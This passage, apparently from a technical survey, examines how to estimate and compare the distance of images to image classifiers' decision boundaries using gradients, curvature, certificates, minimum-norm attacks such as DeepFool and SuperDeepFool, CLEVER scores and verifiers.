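Suppose an image has two pixels, m = 2 and g = (4, 0), and the margin's second derivatives are 3 for the first pixel and −5 for the second, with no interaction between them. Along the gradient only the first pixel changes, and the distance is 0.667, as before. The full model has a shorter solution, of length 0.632, which lowers the first pixel by 0.5 and moves the second by 0.387 in either direction. A first-order step would leave the second pixel unchanged, because at the original image the margin's slope in that direction is zero. However, the margin falls at an increasing rate as the second pixel moves away from its starting value.

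If the first pixel's second derivative is 5 instead of 3, the gradient line never meets the model's boundary, but the full model still has a solution at a distance of 0.693.

The distance found along the line is never smaller than the quadratic model's minimum, because every crossing on the line is also a candidate in the full problem, which has other candidates that may be shorter. Neither distance is a bound on ρ(x), since the network's margin isn't exactly quadratic. As with the first-order estimate, the calculation has to cover every rival class.

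### The cost of curvature

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 input values. The Hessian with respect to these values would have about 23 billion entries for each rival class and take up roughly 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

Most calculations need only the product of H with a vector v. The product g·v is a single number, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is Hv, so a program can get Hv by differentiating twice, without storing H. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) cites Pearlmutter's 1994 result that computing Hv takes about as long as computing the gradient.

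Computing the curvature κ takes one Hessian-vector product per rival class, so the second-order estimate along the gradient takes about twice as much computation as the first-order estimate. A second DeepFool iteration takes about the same amount, but it measures the slope at the point the first iteration reached instead of how the slope changes at the image. Solving the full second-order problem takes many products, because the solver has to find the directions in which the margin curves most.

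Another way to get Hv is by finite differences, which means subtracting the gradient at x from the gradient at x + hv, for some small step h, and dividing by h. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) uses finite differences inside power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian and rescales it, so that the vector gradually turns toward the direction of greatest curvature. The Hessian in that paper is that of a measure of how far the network's output moves. This measure has zero gradient at the unperturbed image, so its second-order term is the first that depends on the direction of the perturbation.

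### ReLU networks have almost no second derivatives

Second-order estimates are problematic for ReLU networks, the most common kind. The logits are affine as long as no ReLU switches, so their second derivatives are exactly zero. Where a unit does switch, the gradient jumps and the second derivative doesn't exist. The curvature of the decision boundary is likewise "everywhere either zero or undefined" (*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, 2018).

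The Hessian H of a ReLU network's logits is zero, so the second-order estimate equals the first-order estimate. The margin's slope still changes, but only at the kinks, and derivatives at a single point don't capture those changes.

Finite differences can detect the kinks, but the result then depends on the step size. In the earlier example, the margin starts at 2, falls at a rate of 4 up to distance 0.25, then falls at a rate of 1 and reaches zero at 1.25.

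| Step h | Change in slope | κ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | no crossing |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.667 |

A single kink is the worst case. A large network has many kinks, and their combined effect over a reasonable distance may look much more like smooth curvature. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* presents a similar view and describes assigning a curvature to a direction by averaging measurements at several sample points. But the estimate is still defined partly by the step, so two studies that use different steps aren't measuring quite the same thing.

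Another option is to take second derivatives of the training loss, which curves even when the logits don't. For a ReLU network with softmax and the usual cross-entropy loss, Singla and colleagues derived the loss's Hessian exactly:

W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

Each column of the matrix W is the gradient of one class's logit, and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. The formula uses only the logits and their first derivatives, so it accounts for the curvature of the softmax but not for any curvature of the logits between the input and the decision boundary.

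For confident predictions, this Hessian gives almost no new direction beyond the gradient's. Singla and colleagues proved that as the predicted class's probability approaches 1 and the number of classes grows, the matrix is left with only one significant direction, parallel to the loss gradient. They were studying maps that show which pixels matter to a prediction. On 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, maps made with and without the Hessian were similar when confidence was high and differed when it was low.

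The loss Hessian can partly correct a distance estimate based on the loss, but using the logits avoids the error that the loss introduces. Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 5 that falls linearly by 1 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 5 away. On the boundary, the loss for the predicted class is ln 2. A linear model of the loss reaches that value at a distance of 103 and a quadratic model at 13.4, while the first-order estimate from the logits is exactly 5.

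The remaining option is a network with smooth activations, such as the sigmoid or the softplus (a rounded version of the ReLU). Its logits have ordinary second derivatives, which are useful for more than estimation.

### From curvature to a guarantee

The curvature at x does not guarantee a bound on ρ(x), because the margin's curvature may change away from x. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) bounds the effect of a perturbation using the gradient and the Hessian's eigenvalues at the image, but the derivation starts from a second-order approximation, so the bound is only as accurate as that approximation. A certificate requires a bound on the curvature at every point the perturbation could reach.

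Suppose every eigenvalue of H lies between −K and K at every input. Then a perturbation of length t leaves a margin of at least m − ‖g‖t − ½Kt². With m = 2, ‖g‖ = 4 and K = 3, this lower bound stays positive until t reaches about 0.431, so no tie with that class is closer than that. A perturbation directly against the gradient leaves a margin of at most m − ‖g‖t + ½Kt², which reaches zero at about 0.667, so a tie must exist within that distance. The distance to the nearest tie with that class is therefore between 0.431 and 0.667.

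Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, built a certificate on this principle that is sometimes exact. For a fixed number η, they minimise

½‖e‖² + η m(x + e)

over all perturbations e. At the nearest tie the margin is zero, so the expression equals half the squared distance. The minimum over all perturbations can't be larger than that, which makes it a lower bound whatever the value of η.

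Such a minimum is normally hard to find, because the margin of a deep network can have many local minima. The Hessian of the expression is the identity matrix plus ηH. Because K limits the curvature, this sum has no negative eigenvalue when η lies between −1/K and 1/K. The expression is then convex, so any minimum that gradient descent finds is the global one. The algorithm tries up to 30 values of η, halving the interval each time, with up to 20 gradient steps for each. The certificate is the length of the final perturbation.

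The certificate is exact if the margin at the final point is zero. The point is then a real tie, so the distance can't be more than the perturbation's length, and by the lower bound it can't be less. One can check this separately for each image.

Singla and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, using fully connected sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. For normally trained networks of two, three and four layers, the certificate was exact on 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01% of images. Adding a penalty on the curvature bound during training raised these shares to 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53%, but lowered accuracy (from 98.22% to 95.24% for four layers).

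They also compared average certificates with those of CROWN, a method that bounds slopes instead of curvature. This comparison used a weaker penalty than the strictest runs above.

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | normal | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 3 | normal | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 4 | normal | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 2 | curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
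| 4 | curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

For the normally trained four-layer network, CROWN proves an average distance about 43 times as large as the curvature-based certificate does. The gap comes from the curvature bound, K. For networks of three or more layers, Singla and Feizi compute K from products of the layers' norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector), and any looseness in these products builds up with depth. A certificate near zero on such a network mostly reflects a poor bound on the curvature.

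The curvature limit can be tighter if it only has to hold near the image. For two-layer networks, Singla and Feizi used the first certificate as the radius of a safe region, recomputed the limit inside it, and repeated this five times. The average certificate of a normally trained network rose from 0.501 to 0.585. The same approach gave no significant improvement on deeper networks.

These numbers may differ from ρ(x) because, unless stated otherwise, the experiments certify only against the runner-up class. "Exact" therefore means exact for one pair of classes.

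The method doesn't cover the architectures of interest here. It needs smooth activations, although Singla and Feizi also give a variant for two-layer ReLU networks, based on a quadratic lower bound on the margin. *Fantastic Four* (2019), by the same two researchers, gives fast upper bounds on the norms of convolutional layers. For most layers of a ResNet-18, these bounds were at most about 1.5 times the true value. The researchers used them to certify a network with only one convolutional layer. Overestimating the norms of ten layers by a factor of 1.5 each would make their product about 58 times too large. A second-order extension of the CLEVER score also uses a bound on curvature, but estimates that bound from samples.

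### How curved are real decision boundaries?

Most measurements concern the curvature of the decision boundary, which is different from κ. Suppose the margin is 2 − 4t + 1.5t², where t is the distance moved in one fixed direction, and movement in other directions has no effect. Then κ is 3 at the image, but the boundary is flat. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues stress that a flat boundary doesn't imply that the function that defines it is even approximately linear. Roughly, κ affects how far the boundary seems to be from x, and the boundary's curvature affects which of its points is nearest.

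The signs can also be confusing. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) defines curvature as positive when the boundary bows toward the image. The boundary in the two-pixel example has positive curvature because the margin's second derivative with respect to the second pixel is negative.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard defined the curvature of a boundary in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) by fitting balls against it. At each boundary point, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the point and stays inside that side's class region, then keep the smaller of the two. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius of these balls over the whole boundary, so a hyperplane has curvature zero.

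They didn't compute this number for real networks, because it is hard to approximate in high dimensions, but they did test a prediction. If the boundary is flat enough and an attacker can only perturb the input within a random s-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, the shortest label-changing perturbation should be about √(n/s) times ρ(x). On LeNet and two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, with s between a quarter and a hundredth of n, the average perturbation was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length.

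This fits a nearly flat boundary, but the theorem only shows that low curvature is enough to produce the result, so other shapes might produce it too. The team also plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing the worst-case perturbation and a random direction. For VGG-F and a CIFAR-10 LeNet, the boundary in these slices was nearly straight over distances more than a hundred times ρ(x), except at corners where the boundaries of two classes met.

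Sampling random directions is a poor way to find the rare ones along which the boundary curves, though. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went on to study curvature near data points in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), published in 2018 as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*. They found that the boundary is flat along most directions. According to the 2017 review, the numerical results show large curvature along a few directions, and these directions explain much of the classifier's robustness.

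Depth may make those few directions more curved. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that, in networks with random weights, some of the boundary's principal curvatures (its curvatures along perpendicular directions, ordered from the largest down) grew exponentially with depth. Training could change this a great deal, so the result is a reason to check trained deep networks but isn't evidence about them.

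*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measured principal curvatures at 50 boundary points. The average of these curvatures was smaller on boundaries between two test images than on boundaries between a test image and an adversarial one. The sample is small, but it suggests that the part of the boundary that determines ρ(x) is more curved than a typical part. A second-order method that samples a few random directions could therefore find almost no curvature and still get the direction of the smallest perturbation wrong.

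### Fisher information measures a change in output

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robustness measure that also uses a quadratic form, but to approximate the change in a network's output probabilities rather than to estimate a distance. The change is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a small perturbation e, it is approximately ½ eᵀFe, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the input. The largest eigenvalue of F, written ‖F‖, determines the most that a small perturbation of a given length can change the probabilities. A network's score is the average of ‖F‖, or of 1/‖F‖, over a set of images.

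For a softmax classifier, F measures how much the logits' gradients differ, with each class weighted by its probability. In a ReLU network, it is the same matrix as the loss Hessian of Singla and colleagues. F contains no information about the logits' curvature, and its definition doesn't involve the decision boundary.

Rescaling the logits changes ‖F‖ but not ρ(x). With two classes and a logit margin z, ‖F‖ is p(1 − p)‖∇z‖², where p is the predicted class's probability. If doubling all the logits takes z from 5 to 10, ‖F‖ falls by a factor of 37, and the network looks far more robust by this measure. Zhang and colleagues regard the weighting by confidence as an advantage over measures based on gradients alone. It may be an advantage for studying changes in probabilities, but it makes ‖F‖ unsuitable as a substitute for distance.

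The measure takes little compute for networks with few classes. F has no more nonzero eigenvalues than there are classes, so for CIFAR-10 one can compute its largest eigenvalue from a 10-by-10 matrix instead of the full 3,072-by-3,072 matrix.

Zhang and colleagues also rank four architectures by upper bounds on how much their layers can amplify a change. From least to most robust, they are DenseNet121, VGG16 (a plain stack of convolutional layers), ResNet18 (which adds shortcuts around pairs of layers) and ViT-B-16 (a transformer for images). They call this ranking a theoretical trend and warn that trained weights and data can alter it. They report that their experiments largely agree with it, and that DenseNet121 was the least robust.

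The designs alone do not determine the order. If every weight matrix has norm 1, the paper's formulas and layer counts give a bound of 1 for VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet18, which reverses the order of those two. Under the same assumption, DenseNet121 has by far the largest bound of the three convolutional networks, because its formula multiplies 58 factors of 2. But the actual amplification can be small even when its upper bound is large, and neither the bound nor the amplification measures ρ(x).

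## How close do the estimates come to the true distance?

Testing an estimate of ρ(x) requires a more accurate measurement of that distance. For small networks, a verifier can provide one. For large networks, the reference is usually the shortest label-changing perturbation found by a slower search, which is only an upper bound. If this reference is longer than the true distance, it makes an accurate estimate look too low and can hide an overestimate.

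### The first-order estimate

Etmann and colleagues compared the first-order estimate with the Carlini–Wagner attack in the ℓ2 norm. This attack works like the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues, but uses the logit margin instead of the network's loss. They tested 16 fairly shallow MNIST networks and seven fine-tuned versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network for ImageNet, on 1,000 validation images each.

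They plotted the estimate against the attack's distance for every image, using one network from each dataset, and described the correlation as high in both plots. They also compared medians across the networks and found the size of the estimate "rather realistic". They concluded that the estimate approximates ρ(x) adequately, even for the highly non-linear networks used on ImageNet.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 wavelet coefficients that summarise each image's patterns at several scales. The network classified 84% of test images correctly. As a reference, they searched for the nearest point at which the network's two outputs are equal. No optimiser is guaranteed to find the nearest such point, but the several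 they tried almost always converged to the same one.

The first-order estimate was too small by a factor of about two for images less than 0.01 from the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because correlation ignores any constant factor. If every estimate were half the true distance, the correlation would be perfect. But the errors Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found were not a constant factor. Suppose one image is 0.2 from the boundary and its estimate is 5 times too small, while another is 0.4 away and its estimate is 20 times too small. The estimates are then 0.04 and 0.02, which reverses the images' order. Errors like these would weaken the correlation and would also have shown up in the medians of Etmann's group.

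The choice of outputs doesn't explain the conflict either. Etmann's group linearised the logits, while Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used softmax outputs. With two classes, an estimate from probabilities is larger than one from logits by the factor sinh(z)/z derived earlier. Using logits would therefore have made Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's estimates even smaller.

The networks themselves are a more likely explanation. If an estimate is 20 times too small, the gradient at the image is 20 times as steep as the average slope on the shortest path to the boundary. Etmann's group trained all their networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient at the training images, which discourages this steepness. They also suspect that the penalty made their ImageNet networks more linear. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used a smooth activation function and trained with dropout, which randomly switches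 off units. Neither team tested the other's kind of network, so this explanation is unproven.

A second-order estimate along the gradient would not have fixed errors this large, because it is never more than twice the first-order one.

Some further evidence suggests that the estimate works best at short range. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, used the same kind of ratio to estimate the distance between one network's decision boundary and the boundary of an average over many networks trained from different starting weights. They report that the ratio becomes more accurate as the networks get wider. The distance also shrinks with width, which alone could explain the improvement.

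### Searching along the gradient

The first-order formula predicts a direction and a length, and most of the error that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found was in the length. When they kept the direction but searched along it until the two outputs were equal, the distance was on average 1.06 times the distance to the nearest boundary point they knew of. For 7% of the images, the search left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

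The direction was often wrong too, especially for images far from the boundary, but this adds surprisingly little to the distance. If the boundary is flat and the search runs at an angle θ to the shortest path, it travels ρ(x)/cos θ to reach the boundary. An angle of 20° adds 6% to the distance, and 45° adds 41%.

With more than two classes, the search for the smallest perturbation also has to move toward the right class. When Etmann's group searched along the gradient of the training loss, they consistently found longer perturbations than with their more elaborate attacks. The loss gradient mixes the directions toward all the rival classes, whereas the first-order formula uses only the direction toward the nearest one. In a two-class network, the two directions are the same.

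Brau and colleagues analysed how far the result of a line search can be from the true distance ρ(x). The search starts at the image and moves directly against the margin's gradient until it first meets the decision boundary, at distance t. Since that point lies on the boundary, t is an upper bound on ρ(x). When there are several rival classes, one of their two methods runs a separate search for each class and keeps the shortest distance.

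They prove that the difference between t and ρ(x) is bounded within a band of some width σ around the boundary. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so it runs along the gradient at the nearest boundary point. For an image close to the boundary, the gradient at the image points in almost the same direction. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) restates one of the underlying results, that the angle between the two gradients can be kept below any given value, however small, by staying close enough to the boundary. If the boundary were flat and the angle between the gradients at most 20°, ρ(x) would be between 0.94t and t.

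The width of the band depends on the network's first and second derivatives. If the gradient changes direction quickly, the band is narrow. ReLU networks have no second derivatives at their kinks, so the theory doesn't apply to them directly.

To use the bound on a particular image, we also need to know that the image lies inside the band. Brau and colleagues estimated σ from experiments and used it to derive a lower bound on the size of perturbation needed to change the label. They ran several strong attacks, and none found a perturbation smaller than this bound. This supports the estimate of σ but, unlike a certificate, doesn't prove that no smaller perturbation exists.

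### DeepFool's errors and SuperDeepFool's correction

DeepFool recomputes the gradient at every step, which might make it more accurate than a single search along the first gradient. A minimal perturbation must end on the decision boundary and be perpendicular to the boundary there. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool's perturbations for both properties.

To test whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the decision boundary, the perturbations for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were gradually shrunk, and the labels were checked at each step. If the perturbations ended on the boundary, shrinking them even slightly would restore most of the correct labels. But the share of wrong labels dropped sharply only when the perturbations were about 90% of their original length. DeepFool therefore typically goes about 10% too far in the direction of its perturbation.

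The perturbations were much less accurate in direction. The team measured the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, which should be close to zero. The table gives the angles for three CIFAR-10 networks, converted from the team's average cosines. WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 layers.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 27° | 23° |
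| ResNet-18 | 82° | 44° |
| WRN-28-10 | 78° | 37° |

On the two deeper networks, DeepFool's perturbations are closer to parallel to the boundary than perpendicular to it. DeepFool provably converges to a boundary point if the boundary is close enough and the gradient stays large enough and changes slowly enough, but the proof doesn't cover the angle between the perturbation and the boundary.

SuperDeepFool corrects the angle by adding a projection step. In its main version it works as follows:

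1. Run DeepFool until the label changes, and let r be the total perturbation from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient g, at the new point, of the margin between the original class and the new one.
3. Replace r with its projection onto g, which is (r·g / ‖g‖²) g.
4. If this restores the original label, go back to step 1 from the new point. Otherwise stop.

The projection keeps the part of the perturbation along the gradient and discards the part perpendicular to it. In the earlier example with the margin a² + 4b² − 4 and the starting point (2, 1), DeepFool's perturbation was 0.566 long, while the nearest boundary point was 0.558 away. Projecting shortens the perturbation to 0.554, which is just short of the boundary. One more DeepFool step reaches the boundary with a length of 0.559, so the projection and this extra step together remove about four fifths of the error.

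The improvement on real networks is far larger. The table shows the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations and the average number of gradients computed per image.

| Network | DeepFool, length | SuperDeepFool, length | DeepFool, gradients | SuperDeepFool, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 14 | 25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.09 | 23 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 | 0.80 | 34 | 49 |
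| Robustly trained network, MNIST | 5.31 | 1.37 | 43 | 52 |

DeepFool's perturbations are 1.7 to 3.9 times as long as SuperDeepFool's. Going 10% too far along the line can't account for a difference that large, so most of the excess must come from the direction of the perturbation.

The team also tried other schedules on another CIFAR-10 network, where DeepFool alone had a median of 0.15. Alternating one DeepFool step with one projection gave 0.13, and running DeepFool to the boundary before each projection gave 0.10. Projecting three times after each step instead of once gave a worse result, 0.14, possibly because repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress toward the boundary.

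DeepFool's error varies so much from network to network that it can distort comparisons. Adversarial training moved the boundary of ResNet-50 about four times farther away when measured with DeepFool, but about nine times farther when measured with SuperDeepFool. The angles also suggest that DeepFool is fairly accurate on LeNet but poor on much deeper networks. If so, using it to compare LeNet with those networks would make the deeper networks look more robust than they are.

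These results also weaken the evidence from Etmann's group. On a normally trained ResNet-50, the median perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.21, more than twice SuperDeepFool's 0.09. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the medians were 1.17 and 0.80. Etmann's group used their own fine-tuned networks and another implementation of the attack, so the excess may have been smaller there. But if their reference distances were also too long, a first-order estimate that matched them was too high, which is the opposite of the error that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found.

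The estimate also depends on how long the attack runs. On the MNIST network, cutting an attack called ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100 made its median perturbation four times as long. With the same cut, an attack called FMN changed 68% of the labels instead of 89%.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

The CLEVER score replaces the denominator of the first-order estimate. Instead of the gradient's norm at the image, it uses an estimate of the largest norm within some radius R of the image:

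min { mₖ(x) / Lₖ : k ≠ F(x) }

Here Lₖ is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within that radius. The margin can't fall by more than Lₖ per unit of distance, so it can't reach zero before the distance mₖ(x)/Lₖ. If every Lₖ is correct and the score is at most R, the score is a lower bound on ρ(x).

In the earlier example, the margin starts at 2 and its rate of fall jumps from 4 to 20. The true distance is 0.3, and the first-order estimate is 0.5. With L = 20, CLEVER gives 0.1, which is a valid lower bound but only a third of the true distance. If the later rate is 1 instead of 20, L is 4 and CLEVER gives 0.5, while the true distance is 1.25.

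L can rarely be computed exactly for a deep network. CLEVER estimates it by computing gradients at random points near the image, recording the largest norm in each batch, and fitting an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. If the sample misses the steepest region, the estimate of L is too small and the score can be higher than ρ(x). In the first example, a sample that misses the stretch with slope 20 gives L = 4 and a score of 0.5. Brau and colleagues point out that the accuracy depends strongly on the number of gradients, so an accurate score takes a long time to compute.

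The second-order extension of CLEVER samples curvature instead. It estimates K, the largest curvature near the image, and uses it in the curvature-based certificate's lower bound on the margin. The result is a valid lower bound only if the estimated K is an upper bound on the curvature. The extension also requires a network with second derivatives.

In 2018 Ian Goodfellow objected that CLEVER estimates a lower bound without guaranteeing one, and that gradient masking can make the estimate far too high. For example, a network might first round each pixel to one of a few levels. Small changes to the input usually leave the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Every gradient CLEVER samples is then zero, and the score takes its largest possible value, R. But a small perturbation can still push many pixels past a rounding threshold and change the label.

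Weng and co-workers replied the same year with a way to handle such a step. The network still rounds its input, but the program treats the rounding as a smooth function when it computes gradients. This works if the person measuring the network knows which step hides the gradients. It helps less if the gradients are small because of how the network was trained, since there is then no single step to replace.

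The same problem affects the other measures. A tiny gradient makes the first-order estimate far too large, and therefore DeepFool's first step too. Other gradient-based attacks may find no useful direction. On the robustly trained MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the label of fewer than 5% of the images, while SuperDeepFool and ALMA changed every one. Someone who had run only the Carlini–Wagner attack could easily have concluded that the network was almost impossible to fool. The difference between the attacks doesn't prove that the network masks its gradients.

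### Distances from a verifier

A verifier avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on finding a perturbation. Bosman and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances for 12 fully connected MNIST networks on the first 100 training and first 100 test images, leaving out those that a network misclassified. They searched over perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002 and gave the verifier up to an hour for each query.

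Of the 2,301 searches, 2,240 located the distance to within 0.002. The other 61 were less precise because a query ran out of time or memory. On one of these networks, about two thirds of the correctly classified training images had distances above 0.04, so an error of 0.002 is small for most images. A search took about 12 queries and almost two hours on average, with two queries running in parallel.

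Results for larger networks were much less precise. In the table, a search is unresolved if a query failed at a perturbation size between the largest that the verifier proved safe and the smallest at which it found a label change. The gap is the average difference between those two sizes, excluding images for which no query succeeded.

| Network | Training | Unresolved | No query succeeded | Average gap |
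|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | normal | 5% | 0% | 0.002 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | normal | 76% | 0% | 0.012 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | normal | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | normal | 12% | 19% | 0.004 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 3% | 60% | 0.027 |

The residual network's gap of 0.004 is about the size of one search step on CIFAR-10. For some images on the CIFAR-10 networks, the largest perturbation size that the verifier could prove safe was zero, so the gap is as large as the distance being measured.

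As a baseline for judging correlations, Bosman and colleagues' MNIST results can be used to compare the distances of the same images on different networks. The rank correlation between these distances, averaged over all pairs of networks, was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Some images are therefore easier to perturb than others whatever the network. An estimate whose rank correlation with ρ(x) is only 0.4 orders the images little better than the distances from another network would.

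Bosman and colleagues also found that the distances on 11 of the 12 networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. They suggest this may be because gradients in normally trained networks tend to be nearly log-normal and loosely influence the distances. If the margin were fixed, the first-order formula would produce this pattern, because dividing a constant by a log-normal gradient gives a log-normal distance. But the margins also vary between images, and they leave the question open.

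### The shortest perturbation known

When verification takes too much computation, the best available reference is the shortest perturbation that any attack has found. The AttackBench benchmark introduced a way to score attacks against this reference, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extended it to combinations of attacks. They run a pool of minimum-norm attacks on each image and keep the shortest perturbation.

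The score is called the attack optimality index. It compares areas under robustness curves, but one can also write it in terms of distances. Let d be the distance that an attack finds for an image, d* the shortest distance that any attack in the pool finds, and D the largest value of d* among the images. The index is

Σ (D − d) / Σ (D − d*)

where the sums run over the correctly classified images and any d above D counts as D. An index of 1 means that the attack found the shortest known perturbation for every image.

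The index is not a percentage error in the distance. Suppose the shortest known distances for two images are 0.1 and 0.3, and an attack finds 0.12 and 0.3. The index is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, although the attack's average perturbation is only 5% too long. The index would also be 0.9 if the attack failed on the second image, because the failure would count as a distance of 0.3.

Scionis and colleagues used 17 robustly trained networks to choose a combination of attacks, then tested it on 13 others. They compared it with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that checks one perturbation size at a time. To get a curve from AutoAttack, they ran it at ten sizes and interpolated. The table gives the average index over the 13 networks, in percent. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

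| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination, 4,000 queries | Combination, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

The averages are all high, but results for individual networks can differ more. For one ImageNet network in the ℓ2 norm, the index was 93.7% for AutoAttack and 98.4% for the larger combination. At a perturbation size of 3, that network's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination.

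A single attack's estimate can be much further from the true distance. In the SuperDeepFool tests on a normally trained ResNet-50, the median perturbation size was 0.09 for SuperDeepFool, 0.10 for ALMA, FAB and FMN, 0.17 for DDN, 0.21 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.31 for DeepFool. Computing more gradients did not necessarily give a smaller perturbation. Carlini–Wagner computed more than 80,000 per image and ALMA computed 100, yet ALMA's median was about half as large.

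Scionis and colleagues argue that no single attack comes equally close on every image and network, so keeping the best result for each image can be better than using the strongest attack alone. Their ℓ2 combination divides its queries among several attacks, some with random restarts. DeepFool is not one of them, and the first-order estimate is used only as a starting guess in one attack, a minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent. That attack uses the margin and the dual norm of the gradient to choose its first search radius, then shrinks the radius after each success and expands it after each failure.

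The shortest known perturbation is only an upper bound on ρ(x), and a stronger pool of attacks could lower it. Every attack in this pool relies on the network's gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool can't faithfully evaluate networks that hide their gradients. All the attacks might fail on such a network, and an index close to 1 would then mean only that the attack did as well as the rest of the pool.

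## What has to be held fixed when two networks are compared?

Two people could rank the same two networks differently even if they knew ρ(x) exactly for every test image, because the norm, the pixel scale, the kind of average and the treatment of misclassified images can each reverse the order.

### Norm and preprocessing

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, compared classifiers in ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts the pixels that change. Five of their models classified between 98.5% and 99.1% of unperturbed test images correctly:

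- a plain convolutional network
- a convolutional network that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1
- a network by Madry and co-workers, adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3
- ABS (analysis by synthesis), which learns a generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image
- Binary ABS, which also rounds the pixels

The table gives the median distance, using the best of many attacks on each image.

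| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 9 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Convolutional, rounded pixels | 11 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Adversarially trained | 4 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| ABS | 22 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Binary ABS | 36 | 1.3 | 0.44 |

The adversarially trained network ties for second in ℓ∞, the norm used in its training, but comes last in ℓ0. ABS ranks first in ℓ2 and fourth in ℓ∞. Rankings also depend on the norm for larger images. Of 20 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues ranked, the best in ℓ∞ was in the bottom half in every other norm.

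The first two rows show the effect of one preprocessing step, rounding the pixels, which quadruples the ℓ∞ median but slightly lowers the ℓ2 median. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding removes a small change to every pixel. In ℓ2, an attacker can instead concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels and push those past 0.5.

A more common kind of preprocessing subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.1 in the original pixels becomes 0.4. Perturbation sizes for two networks with different preprocessing can therefore be compared only in the original pixel units. When the three colour channels have different standard deviations, no single factor converts an ℓ2 length back to those units, and the smallest perturbation after preprocessing may not be the smallest in the original pixels. The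 search itself then has to measure length in the original pixels.

### Dividing by the length of the image

The averages that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used to compare attacks are relative to the length of each image:

(1/N) Σ ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

Here N is the number of test images and r(x) is DeepFool's perturbation.

Dividing the perturbation's length by the image's length makes the pixel scale irrelevant, since going from a 0–1 range to a 0–255 range multiplies both lengths by 255. But the result still depends on which colour counts as zero. On the 0–1 scale, with black as zero, a 28 by 28 image with 100 white pixels on a black background has an ℓ2 length of 10, while the inverted image has a length of about 26. Suppose a second network inverts its input and then applies the original classifier. The inverted image is exactly as far from the second network's boundary as the original image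 is from the original classifier's, but its normalised distance is about 2.6 times smaller.

Dividing each distance by the image's norm also gives more weight to dark images, which have small norms, and can change a ranking. Suppose two images have norms 5 and 20. Network A's distances are 1 and 1, and network B's are 0.5 and 2. The average distance is 1 for A and 1.25 for B, but the normalised average is 0.125 for A and 0.1 for B.

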